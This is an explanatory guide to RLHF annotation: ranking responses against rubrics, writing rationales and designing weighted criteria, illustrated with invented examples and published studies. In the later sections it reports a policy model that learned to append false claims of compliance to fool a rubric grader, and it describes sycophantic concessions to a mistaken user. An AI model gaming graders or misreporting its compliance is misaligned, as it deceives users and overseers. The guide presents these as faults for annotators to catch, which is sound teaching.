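# Ranking several AI responses against a rubric and writing the reasons used in training

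## The task and what its results are used for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people are likely to prefer. It needs human judgements, which the companies that build models pay people to produce. The general term for these people is annotators, though companies also call them labelers, contributors or experts. In one common form of the work, an annotator reads a prompt (a request, with any earlier conversation) and several model responses to it. The annotator judges each response against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, ranks the responses from best to worst, and writes down the reasons. The order is called a stack ranking, and each written reason is called a rationale.

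### One task from start to finish

bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), a report on the platforms that broker this labour, defines a task as a self-contained unit of work in which a contractor evaluates, corrects or generates data for training a model. Take an invented one. An office manager types: "Our team meeting has moved from Tuesday 3 March to Thursday 5 March at 14:00, and from room 4 to room 2B. Write an email to the team, 80 words at most, and ask for agenda items by noon the day before."

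The annotator sees this prompt and four emails, lettered A to D. The screen doesn't show model names, because a familiar name could bias the annotator's judgement. A rubric with four criteria appears beside the emails.

Email A is correct and a little stiff. Email B is the best written of the four, but it asks for agenda items by noon on Thursday, two hours before the meeting starts. Email C has every detail right and runs to 130 words. Email D never mentions the room, so the team will go to room 4. The annotator marks them like this:

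| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new date, time and room | no issues | no issues | no issues | major issues |
| Asks for agenda items by noon on Wednesday 4 March | no issues | major issues | no issues | no issues |
| Has at most 80 words | no issues | no issues | major issues | no issues |
| Reads as a note to colleagues | minor issues | no issues | no issues | no issues |

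B, C and D have one major issue each, so the annotator has to decide which fault would cause the manager the most trouble. C is too long, but the manager can see that at a glance and shorten it. B gives the wrong deadline, which is easy to miss in a quick reading and will probably go out to the team. D sends people to the wrong room. The annotator therefore submits the order A, C, B, D.

The ranking also comes with preference strengths and rationales. Preference strength shows the engineers how far apart neighbouring responses are. Here, A is better than C, C is better than B, and B is only slightly better than D. The rationale for ranking C over B might read: "C is 50 words over the limit, but every detail is right. B asks for agenda items by noon on Thursday, the day of the meeting, but the prompt asks for them the day before."

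Few projects require all of this. Some collect only scores and a single winner, while others collect a preference with a sentence or two of explanation.

### The record that engineers receive

Scale AI, one of the larger suppliers of such data, publishes a sample of what its customers get back. In Scale AI's *Rubrics*, a page of developer documentation, the sample prompt asks a model to put three names and three sums of money into a table and sort it by name. Two models have responded. The annotator has written the criteria during the task, to suit this one prompt. The record has these parts:

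| Part of the record | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Task, project and batch numbers, status, times | Which job this was and when the annotator finished it |
| User message | The prompt |
| Response, with a `source_id` | The text, and an identifier for the model that wrote it |
| Annotations on each response | One mark per criterion: no issues, minor issues or major issues |
| Annotations on the whole turn | The criteria themselves and a `selected_model_id`, the winner |

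Both responses have a proper table. The first has major issues with the sorting and minor issues with a criterion about bold headers, while the second is sorted correctly but has major issues with the headers. The annotator selected the second, perhaps because the user asked for sorting, which the sample labels an "objective" criterion, and never mentioned bold headers, which it labels "implicit". This sample contains no rationale to confirm this. Scale AI lists a `justification` field and a `likert_value` (a rating on a numbered scale) among the common additions, and an engineer would need the `justification` field to know how the annotator weighed the two faults.

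The sample also has no field for a full order. Two responses don't need one, because the winner determines the order. For the four emails, a record that held only "A selected" would leave out the judgement that a long email is better than one with a wrong deadline, which was the hardest part of the work. A project that wants a stack ranking has to add a field for it.

The `source_id` lets engineers count how often each model wins. Scale AI's page does not specify whether annotators see it too.

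### From an order to a changed model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic public account of what happens next. It explains how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

Contractors first wrote good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. For each prompt in a second set of about 33,000, the team then asked a contractor to rank between four and nine responses. A ranking can be split into preference pairs, each with a better and a worse response, so four responses give six pairs. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training pushes the number for the better response above the number for the worse one.

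In the last step, the policy model, which users will eventually talk to, wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and training made high-scoring responses more likely.

So a ranking affects the policy model indirectly, through the reward model. Annotators don't read most of what the policy model writes during training. The reward model scores it instead, based only on the annotators' past choices. If the people who ranked emails like the four above kept overlooking wrong deadlines, the reward model would learn to score fluent emails with wrong deadlines highly, and the policy model would learn to write more of them.

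To test how well a reward model can stand in for human labelers, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. People preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained using a reward model, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the labelers and the researchers who instructed them.

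The judgements are used to evaluate models as well as train them, and in the InstructGPT project the same contractors did both kinds of labeling. To evaluate the finished models, they compared responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, and rated each response from 1 to 7. The team told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same responses could therefore be ranked differently under the two instructions, so anyone who reuses old rankings for a new purpose needs to know which instruction the annotators had.

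The third use is finding faults. Labelers answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it followed the instruction, kept to a stated constraint or contained made-up information. On tasks where the response should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT's responses contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Nobody could have learned that, or what to fix, from a win rate. The team dropped a question about whether an output was "potentially harmful" because labelers had to speculate too much about how somebody might use the text, and replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content.

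One rubric can have more than one of these uses. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes contractors who write scoring guides that AI developers use both to teach their models and to evaluate them.

### From two summaries to specialist annotators

Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summaries, with a labeler choosing the better of two summaries of the same text. Ouyang and colleagues used most of that method but had labelers rank four to nine responses instead of comparing two, mainly to collect comparisons faster.

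OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test that partly measured how well candidates spotted harmful outputs. It gave them detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The prompts came mostly from people trying early versions of the model in OpenAI's web interface. Over 96% were in English, and they ranged from requests for stories to questions about a document. Labelers had to infer what the user wanted and skip the prompt if they could not tell. OpenAI's paper acknowledges that a labeler who sees only the prompt may infer wrongly.

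Forty generalists can rank summaries and short stories, but they are less useful for a long debugging session or a question in Korean. The public datasets that followed InstructGPT relied at first on crowd workers and volunteers, with little quality control. Some later ones used GPT-4 instead of people, which limited their quality to GPT-4's accuracy as a judge. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and describes the dataset NVIDIA built in response, which has 40,476 samples and is the best-documented public example of this work.

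More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI recruited the annotators for general, science and code prompts, and the company Translated recruited those for 13 languages other than English. Science prompts went to people with a relevant degree, and code prompts went to people who had worked as software engineers. Three to five annotators judged each sample independently. They could search the web to check claims but could not use a language model.

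The responses came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, all of which are now far behind the best. Each sample paired two different models' responses to the same prompt. The annotator chose one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" through "slightly better" in either direction to "Response 2 is much better", or marked neither response as valid. The annotator then justified the choice in 10 to 50 words.

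HelpSteer3-Preference compares only two responses at a time. It is good evidence of how people express preference strength and of the short reasons they give, but it cannot show whether annotators stay as careful when they compare four or nine responses. The InstructGPT paper did use long rankings, but it covers a much smaller group of annotators and older models.

### Who does the work in 2026

Most public information about the workforce in 2026 comes from journalists and from the companies that sell the data. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up that hires professionals on contract for AI developers, gets most of the coverage. Its chief executive told CNN that it recruits software engineers most often, followed by people in finance, medicine and law. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) follows one recruit, the emergency physician Alice Chiao, and reports that Mercor's experts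 consult others in their field, write a rubric and use it to grade responses. Fortune (2026) gives a financial memo and a legal brief as typical examples of the AI work being graded.

The size of this workforce is uncertain, and the figures below support only a rough estimate of tens of thousands. Three sources give the number 30,000 for Mercor, but they count different things. Fortune reports that the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, gives 30,000 as the number who work on the platform each week, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) gives it as the number the company pays every day.

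The InstructGPT researchers wrote the instructions and their contractors applied them. By 2026, contractors often write the criteria too, and the companies have split the work into separate jobs. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers and found that some write rubrics, some grade those rubrics, some use them to grade responses, and some write the ideal response. The person who ranks responses may never meet the person who wrote the criteria, and neither may know which AI company the work is for. Many of the workers also described shrinking time limits, which affect the quality of their work.

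Experts now work alongside the older workforce. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), citing an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, reports that Scale AI's platform Outlier advertised up to $180 an hour for American doctors to evaluate responses and up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines.

### Why people still judge

For some tasks a computer can check the result, by running a program to see whether it works or comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. Developers train on such checks directly. Dzieza links the turn to experts with the limits of automatic checks, reporting that models trained on ordinary human grading had learned to sound clever but remained unreliable, except in software, where they could improve by trial and error against automatic tests. Nobody has such a test for a financial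 analysis. Wang and colleagues make the same point about stories, whose pace and plot no rule can verify.

A program can check only part of the meeting email. It can count the words and search for "4 March", though it would miss "Wednesday", which is just as correct. It can't judge whether the email reads like a note to colleagues, or whether a wrong deadline is worse than 50 extra words. Chiao makes judgements that a program can't test either. She told CNN about responses to medical questions that struck her as misleading or alarmist, which depends on how a worried reader will take them.

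A rubric written by experts helps only as far as the experts agree. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Its chief executive told Gold that this was difficult because people differ about what is funny, and he now thinks the work needs experts who know each place's humour.

Strong language models can also do the judging, and many now do. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists although they had the strongest models, and took this as a sign that specialist judgements remain valuable. This evidence is indirect, because hiring shows only what the developers will pay for. Wang and colleagues also noted that they knew of no study comparing the preferences of a model playing a specialist with those of real specialists.

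## Reading a rubric, and writing one when none is given

The four criteria for the meeting email apply only to that prompt. Some projects use a new list of criteria for every prompt. Others ask annotators to score responses on a fixed set of general axes, such as correctness and clarity. An annotator may be given either kind of rubric or have to write the criteria without help.

### General axes

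The guidelines that Wang and colleagues gave the HelpSteer3 annotators have five axes. Each runs from 1 to 5, with a description (an "anchor") for every score. In shortened form:

| Axis | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and completeness | All wrong, or the wrong task | Right and wrong information mixed, some details missing | Fully correct, nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence and clarity | No clear meaning | Some contradictions, confusing statements or irrelevant content | Clear and consistent throughout |
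| Simple or complex language | A child under 6 can follow it | Takes a high-school education | Takes deep expertise |
| Succinct or verbose language | As short as it can be | Adequate length for the request | Particularly long or detailed for the request |
| Overall helpfulness | Misses the essence of the request | Useful in part, but misses the overall goal in some way | Does what the user wanted, with nothing unnecessary |

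The first two axes also have checkboxes. Under correctness, the annotator ticks a box if the response contains incorrect information, leaves out key information, misses a specific requirement, refuses without good reason or is out of date. The coherence boxes cover irrelevant information, repetition, contradiction, awkward phrasing or formatting, changes of style, a reply in the wrong language, and failure to point out a false premise or an ambiguity in the prompt.

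A tick doesn't always lower the score. Spain won the European football championship in July 2024, so a response that lists only its three earlier wins gets a tick for outdated information. It also loses points for correctness, unless it makes clear how recent its information is. The deduction for replying in the wrong language depends on the harm to the user. An English reply to a Chinese prompt loses two points, on the guidelines' assumption that the user can read English, while a Japanese reply loses four.

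The language and length axes describe a response without judging it. A 5 for verbosity only means the response is long, so adding up all five scores would reward long, difficult text. Wang and colleagues told annotators that these two axes should rarely affect the ranking, except to break a tie. Padding lowers the coherence score, and a response too short to include important information loses points for correctness.

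General axes let engineers compare scores across thousands of unrelated prompts, but they leave a lot to the annotator's judgment. Email D, which left out the room, could get a 4 for correctness, the score for a response with "a small amount of missing information", or a 3, because the missing detail is important. Two careful annotators could easily disagree on that score, though they would hardly disagree on whether the email names room 2B.

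### Criteria with points

Specific criteria often take specialist knowledge to write. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries to develop HealthBench (2025), a test of how models handle conversations about health. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes a set of 5,000 conversations with physician-created rubrics, organised by seven themes and five axes. An average score can hide the failures that matter most to a patient. According to the survey, the best models had doubled their average score within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they were still unreliable in emergencies.

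Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, print a complete rubric with points for a chemistry prompt. The user has a chemical called glyoxal, wants an economical way to turn it into 1,1,4,4-tetramethylcyclohexane, and asks about the hazards. The rubric has 20 criteria, including these:

| Weight | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 5 | The product is 1,1,4,4-tetramethylcyclohexane |
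| 5 | The plan identifies the hazards of each step |
| 3 | The format is clear, with bold section titles |
| 2 | The plan includes tips for working efficiently, such as a trial with small amounts |
| −2 | The plan uses expensive chemicals |
| −10 | The response claims a structure that is geometrically impossible |

Each criterion is either true of a response or not. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

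where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the criterion is true of the response and 0 if it isn't. The positive weights in the chemistry rubric add up to 51, so an impossible structure takes away 10/51, or about a fifth of the full score.

Six of the 20 criteria have negative weights. A response can contain every correct step and still make a false claim, which a list of desirable features would not penalize. Negative criteria are easy to mark the wrong way round, because "true" means the response has the fault.

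### A rubric for a lunch bill

Suppose a user types: "12 people had lunch at £8.50 each plus 10% service. In at most 60 words, state the total and write one sentence asking each person for their share."

Twelve lunches cost £102.00 and the service is £10.20, so the total is £112.20 and each person owes £9.35. A rubric for this prompt might be:

| Criterion | Weight | Explicit or implied | How to check it |
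|---|---|---|---|
| The total is £112.20 | 5 | Explicit | Calculate |
| The share is £9.35 | 5 | Implied: nobody can pay a share without the figure | Calculate |
| There is one sentence addressed to the team | 3 | Explicit, except for the word "team" | Read |
| The response has at most 60 words | 2 | Explicit | Count |
| The sentence is polite | 1 | Implied: it asks colleagues for money | Judge the tone |

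The first four criteria are objective, meaning two people who check carefully should reach the same answer, while politeness is subjective. Whether a criterion is objective doesn't depend on whether the user stated the requirement. For example, the bold headers in Scale AI's sample are an implicit requirement, but anybody can see whether a header is bold.

The weights add up to 16. A response that meets everything except the word limit scores 14/16, and one that gets only the share wrong scores 11/16. A polite response with both figures right also scores 11/16 if it has no sentence to the team and is 70 words long. Most users would probably prefer that last response, because they can write the sentence themselves, whereas if they send a message with the wrong share, they will collect the wrong amount from 12 people. An annotator who agrees should give the share more than 5 points.

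People who can't name their weights can sometimes find them by choosing between pairs of responses. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests a method for this on 80 evaluators from MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences. The method starts with every set of weights that adds up to 1 and gives each criterion at least 0.01. Each choice rules out the sets that favour the rejected response, so the sets left after one, two, four or eight choices are consistent with all the choices so far. Sometimes none are left, because no fixed weights can reproduce all the choices. The paper finds that any remaining weights still need a separate check against the person's actual preferences.

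Some faults should decide the matter whatever else a response does well, and a sum of weights can't guarantee that. In the chemistry rubric, bold titles and practical tips together earn the same five points as the right product. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, get around this with two types of criterion. A hard rule is a requirement that makes a response unacceptable if the response breaks it, and it scores 0 or 1. A principle is a quality that comes in degrees, and it scores from 0 to 100. Their system, ReVeR, combines them as

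$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

where $h$ is the number of hard rules that the response meets and $\bar{p}$ is its average score on the principles. The second part is always less than 1, so no amount of polish can make up for a broken hard rule.

This method treats all hard rules as equal. If the first four lunch criteria were hard rules, a correct message of 61 words would score no better than a 40-word message with the wrong share, apart from any difference in politeness. Weights would separate the two. A project with one or two decisive requirements could treat those as hard rules and weight the rest.

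### Testing a criterion

Rezaei and colleagues collected human-written rubrics for two sets of prompts. The rubrics averaged 10.4 criteria for general prompts and 18.0 for science and mathematics prompts. The writers for both sets followed the same principles. Each criterion should cover one idea, be objective and make sense on its own, and the list should have no overlaps or gaps.

The rubric for the meeting email breaks the first of these. "Gives the new date, time and room" covers three facts, so email D got "major issues" although its date and time were right, and an engineer reading the mark can't tell which fact was missing. Splitting it into three criteria would fix that. "One sentence addressed to the team" also combines two requirements, the number of sentences and the audience. It would be worth splitting if responses often met one and failed the other.

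Two people should also mark a criterion the same way. In their instructions for a model that generates rubrics, Rezaei and colleagues replace "Response is too verbose" with "Response is less than 500 words long". They also replace "Names a 2010 Nobel Prize winner" with a list of acceptable names, so that someone who doesn't know the winners can still check. The lunch rubric has "£9.35" instead of "the correct share" for the same reason. People may also disagree about whether a criterion that mentions hazards "such as toxicity, and flammability" requires a response to name both. Rezaei and colleagues tell their model grader that it doesn't, and a human annotator needs the same instruction.

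Politeness is harder to define. Annotators would agree perfectly on a criterion like "contains the word 'please'", but a rude sentence could pass it and a friendly one could fail. Liu and Wang advise keeping a criterion only if quite different good responses could meet it, and this one would fail that test. It is better to leave politeness to the annotator's judgement and give it a low weight, so that a disagreement changes the score by only one point out of 16.

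A rubric should count each fault only once. Wang and colleagues have a rule for a common case, in which the user asks for a table and gets a bulleted list. The annotator lowers the correctness score, because the response ignored an instruction, but does not also lower the coherence score for formatting.

The lunch rubric has a less obvious overlap. A response that forgets the service charge will give a total of £102.00 and a share of £8.50, and so lose 10 of its 16 points for one mistake. If the writer changed the second criterion to "the share is the stated total divided by 12", the response would lose only 5 points, but it would earn credit for a message that gives everybody too low a share. The user needs both figures, so there is a good case for deducting points for both. A writer who mainly wanted to measure skill at arithmetic might prefer the changed criterion.

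The last test is whether a criterion separates responses that differ in quality. One that every response meets, such as "is in English" for the lunch prompt, can't change their order. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined how many criteria a reward model can do without. They randomly deleted a few criteria from existing training data, in which most rubrics had at least seven, and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by at most 0.42 percentage points from 95.65%. This suggests that many of the criteria repeated each other, although random deletion can't show which ones. Accuracy also measures only how well the model picks a winner, and a criterion that doesn't affect the winner may still help an engineer see what to fix.

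### Before or after reading the responses

An annotator can write a rubric from the prompt alone, or read the responses first and write criteria for the ways they differ. Researchers have built automatic systems that use each method, but models write the new criteria in them, so the results are only indirect evidence about human writers.

Liu and colleagues' system, CDRRM, derives criteria from pairs of responses with a known winner. A model picks the aspects of quality that matter for the prompt and analyses each response on those aspects, quoting the words in the prompt and the response that support each point. It then turns the differences between the responses into a short list of criteria. The researchers keep the list only if a model that applies it picks the known winner. They use about 3,000 of these lists to train a smaller model that writes criteria for new pairs.

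In one CDRRM example, a user asked for an executive summary of a company. One response was a single complete sentence, and the other was a long report with headings and lists that broke off mid-line. A model without a rubric chose the long one and praised its depth. CDRRM produced a criterion against cut-off text, and the same model then chose the short response. Few people would think to write that criterion before seeing the broken ending.

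Across three tests of how well models pick the better response, the model averaged 76.4% accuracy without a rubric, 79.0% with criteria written without the detailed comparison, and 85.8% with CDRRM's criteria. The gap between the last two is good evidence for comparing responses carefully before writing criteria from them. The experiment did not include careful criteria written from the prompt alone, so it's unclear whether criteria based on comparing responses are better than those.

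Rezaei and colleagues start with a rubric that people wrote and add to it during training. Their example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. The original rubric gives two responses the same 9 points, even though one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds a detail about solubility in acid that the user doesn't need.

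Their method, Online Rubrics Elicitation, looks for such differences as the policy model changes. For each prompt, it pairs eight responses from the current model with eight from an earlier version. A second model lists the differences between the responses in each pair that the rubric doesn't yet cover, turns them into weighted criteria, and removes duplicates. About eight new criteria remain, and the training reward includes them along with the original ones.

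The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model both ways and compared the results on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judges which of two responses is better. The win rate was 46.4% with the human-written rubrics alone and 55.0% with criteria from comparisons added. When the added criteria came from single responses instead, it was 48.1%, so the comparison itself seems to help. But much of the improvement probably comes from length, because after a correction for the judge's preference for long responses, adding criteria from comparisons raises the win rate only from 28.0% to 30.4%.

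The printed additions to the chemistry rubric also have problems that a human editor would notice. The experts had already given 5 points for using glyoxal as the starting material and 5 for identifying the hazards of each step. One version of the method added another 4 points for each of these, so a response that misses one loses 9 points instead of 5. The other version's additions are mostly about a protein's protective effect in human neurons, which is unrelated to the question. That may be a mistake in the figure, or the method may have mixed up two prompts.

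Liu and Wang object to drawing criteria from responses at all. Comparing responses shows only how they differ, so it misses any requirement that all of them meet or all of them break. Suppose two responses to the lunch prompt both have the right total. A rubric based on comparing them would not include the total, so a third response that forgot the service charge would lose no points for it. The comparison would also miss the mistake if both responses forgot the service charge. CDRRM's summary example has a related weakness, because its other criterion forbids headings and bullet points that the user did not request, and an excellent summary with two headings would break it.

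ReVeR therefore writes its rubric from the prompt alone. Its instructions are to keep a criterion only if it follows from the request or the type of task, allows for different good responses, is useful for unseen responses, marks a real condition of success or failure, and repeats no other criterion. A requirement stays in the rubric even if every response meets it. This conflicts with the advice to keep only criteria that separate the responses, and the right choice depends on the purpose. A requirement that every response meets makes no difference when ranking four responses once, but it may matter a great deal in a rubric that will score thousands of new responses during training.

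To test the objection, Liu and Wang compared rubrics from several systems with rubrics that experts had written from the prompt alone. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if a rubric covers most of the experts' criteria and adds few others. ReVeR scored 32.1 on chat prompts and 46.3 on prompts with detailed instructions, while the better of two systems that had learned from comparisons scored 23.6 and 34.9. Even ReVeR's rubrics therefore overlapped only partly with the experts' rubrics. This measure favors ReVeR because the experts worked in the same way, and Liu and Wang did not include CDRRM in the test.

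An annotator can combine the two approaches, as Rezaei and colleagues did when they kept the human-written rubric and added to it. The annotator writes criteria from the prompt, reads the responses, and adds a criterion for any important difference that the list misses. If one response to the lunch prompt contains an invented bank account number, a negative criterion for made-up payment details would be fair, since it follows from the task and applies to any response. The annotator then has to check every response against the new criterion, including those already marked.

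### Fidelity, accuracy and usefulness

Liu and Wang found that a rubric can be good in one of three ways without being good in the others. Fidelity is how closely the rubric matches what experts would require. Preference accuracy is how often it gives the highest score to the response people prefer. Downstream usefulness is how much a policy model improves when it trains on the rubric's scores.

Further training made ReVeR's rubric writer slightly more accurate, but its rubrics matched expert rubrics less closely. Liu and Wang rewarded it whenever its rubric gave the preferred response of a pair a strictly higher score than the other. Average accuracy across their tests rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, while F1 against the expert rubrics fell from 32.1 to 27.0 on chat prompts and from 46.3 to 38.1 on prompts with detailed instructions. The rubric writer had dropped some explicit requirements, such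 as that a response be entirely in Spanish, and added general qualities such as accuracy. Ties earned no reward, and a principle scored out of 100 produces fewer ties than a hard rule.

A more accurate judge did not always produce a better policy model either. Liu and Wang trained the same policy model with scores from two other rubric systems, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM. Rubric-ARM was the more accurate judge, at 66.3% against 63.9%. But under one reinforcement learning method, training with Rubric-ARM lowered the policy model's average test score from 53.9 to 51.8, while training with Rubric-RM raised it to 55.1. Under a different training method, both systems improved the model, Rubric-ARM by slightly more. Each policy was trained only once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

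The evidence of the failure itself is easier to trust, because the failure is visible in the text. After training with Rubric-ARM, 56 of the policy model's 541 responses to one test ended with a claim to have followed the instructions, compared with only one before training. Rubric-ARM judges by reading the response, so such a claim can affect its judgment. ReVeR avoids this problem when checking length because it uses a program to count the words.

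## Judging each response: serious, minor and hidden failures

Once the rubric is ready, the annotator judges the responses against it. The lunch prompt asks for the total and one sentence asking each person for their share, in at most 60 words. The letters A to D now refer to the four invented responses below, not the four emails.

| Response | Text |
|---|---|
| A | The total is £112.20. "Hi everyone, could you please send me £9.35 each for lunch, including service?" |
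| B | Lunch came to £112.20 with service. "Hi team, thank you for such good company, and whenever you have a moment, could you please send me £9.00 each?" |
| C | Twelve lunches at £8.50 each come to £102.00 before service. The service charge is 10% of that amount, which is £10.20. Adding £10.20 to £102.00 gives a total of £112.20 for the whole group. Dividing £112.20 by 12 people gives a share of £9.35 for each person, and this figure already includes the service charge. Message to the team: "Everyone owes me £9.35 for lunch, so pay up." |
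| D | The total is £102.00. "Hi all, please could you each send me £8.50 for lunch?" |

### Checking one response

An annotator first decides whether to judge the task at all. Wang and colleagues told the HelpSteer3 annotators to flag and skip several kinds of prompt, including those that contain personal data or need abilities the models might not have, such as internet access.

If the prompt is usable, the annotator restates what the user needs. The person who wrote the lunch prompt presumably paid the bill and wants all of the money back, so a wrong share matters more than a long message. In longer conversations, the HelpSteer3 annotators judged only the last response, but considered everything before it. They could assume that the conversation would continue, so a clarifying question could be the best response.

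The annotator then lists the constraints, which here are the two figures, the single sentence and the word limit. The rubric already contains these, but rereading the prompt sometimes turns up a constraint that is missing from the rubric. In a long conversation, the user may have set such a constraint several messages earlier.

Checking the content usually takes the most time. The annotator needs to redo any arithmetic from the figures in the prompt. Multiplying B's share by 12 gives £108.00, which doesn't match B's total of £112.20. D's share of £8.50 multiplied by 12 does match its total of £102.00, but both figures are wrong, and the annotator will notice only by starting from the prompt, which includes a 10% service charge. The annotator also needs to search to check facts, open the sources, and run code with inputs they have chosen themselves.

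The annotator marks each criterion only after that, and gives any overall score last. An experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) supports this order. Crowdworkers marked responses for ten types of error, but some of the responses had been written by the same model for a different prompt. This mismatch makes a response less relevant without changing whether its facts are true, yet the crowdworkers also marked these responses down for factual errors and self-contradiction. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of a response and let it influence every separate mark.

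With the weights from the lunch rubric, the marks are:

| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total is £112.20 (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The share is £9.35 (5) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| There is one sentence addressed to the team (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The response has at most 60 words (2) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The sentence is polite (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score out of 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 | 6 |

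B and C are only two points apart, although B will cost the user money and C needs only a few seconds of editing. The annotator therefore also records where each fault occurs and what it leads to. For B, the record might read, "The message gives each share as £9.00 instead of £9.35, so the user collects £108.00 and is £4.20 short." For D, it might read, "The total and the message leave out the service charge, so the user is £10.20 short." C has two entries. It is eight words over the limit, so the user has to delete some of the working, and "so pay up" may annoy colleagues unless the user softens it.

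### Judging each response alone

All of this happens before any comparison, because a comparison hides any fault the responses share. Wang and colleagues had annotators score each response and explain its helpfulness without mentioning the other, and only then state a preference. If the annotator had seen only B and D, B would have looked accurate, because its total is right and its share is closer. But both messages ask for too little money, and an engineer who read only "B is more accurate than D" would not learn that.

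Showing annotators several responses together can also help. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to write critiques of code. They showed contractors four critiques of the same code at once because people's ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across separate tasks. Hosking and colleagues showed two responses at a time for a similar reason, but collected a separate score for each. Their design suggests a workable compromise in which the annotator sees all the responses at once but marks each one only against the prompt and the rubric.

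### Serious and minor failures

A failure is serious if a user who relies on the response gets the wrong result, comes to harm or has to redo the main task. It is minor if the user can easily fix it or live with it. B and D have serious failures because both leave part of the bill unpaid. C's two failures are minor.

The same fault can be minor for one user and serious for another. Suppose the user has to paste the response into a form that cuts off everything after 60 words. C would then end at "Everyone", and the team would see the arithmetic but not the request for money.

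Wang and colleagues told annotators to weigh the overall impact of a response's errors instead of counting them. In their example, a user asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. Spain won it in Berlin on 14 July 2024. One response correctly names Spain but gives the date as 13 July and the city as Munich. The other names England but gets the date and city right. The first response ranks higher, even though it has two errors and the second has one, because the user asked about the winner. If the user had asked when and where the final took place, the ranking would presumably be reversed. Wang and colleagues also told annotators to ignore small typos and grammatical errors when ranking, unless they make a response hard to read or the responses are otherwise equal.

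People who agree that something is a mistake may still disagree about how much it matters. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a language model looked for mistakes in published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 it reported. The model classed 76 of these as more substantive and the researchers classed 86 that way, but only 62 were in both groups. If an annotator writes down the consequence of a mistake, such as "the user is £4.20 short", a reviewer can at least see the basis for the annotator's judgement.

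### Failures that a quick reading misses

A nuanced failure is one that a quick reading misses. It can be serious or minor, but it often does more damage than an obvious fault of the same size, because the user acts on the response without knowing anything is wrong. The failure in B is easy to miss because the response is friendly and well written, the total is right, and £9.00 looks like a sensible round figure.

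A right answer can come from wrong reasoning. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. It gets 1/4, which is correct. Crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, which is wrong, so a pupil who copies the method will soon make mistakes. Comparing the final answer with an answer key won't expose the faulty method. The annotator has to follow each step or try the method on other numbers.

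Some responses falsely claim to have followed the instructions. If C ended with "58 words", a hurried annotator might believe it, and only counting the words would reveal the error. The policy model that Liu and Wang trained with Rubric-ARM learned to add claims of compliance to its responses.

The error can also come from the user. "Why did England win Euro 2024?" has a false premise, and a fluent response about England's tactics accepts it. The annotator can catch this by restating the premise as "England won Euro 2024" and looking it up. Wang and colleagues told annotators to tick the false-premise box only when leaving the premise uncorrected makes the response confusing or misleading, so a response that sensibly ignores a slip in the prompt is not at fault.

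Responses that agree with a mistaken user tend to come later in a conversation. Suppose the user replies to response A with "Surely it's £8.50 each?", and the next response opens with an apology and changes the share to £8.50. The user has given an opinion but no new information. An annotator who works out the share before reading the user's objection is less likely to accept it.

An invented source often combines a real journal and a real researcher with an article that doesn't exist. Searching for the exact title usually shows whether the article exists. If it does, the annotator still has to find the relevant passage, because a real article may not support the claim.

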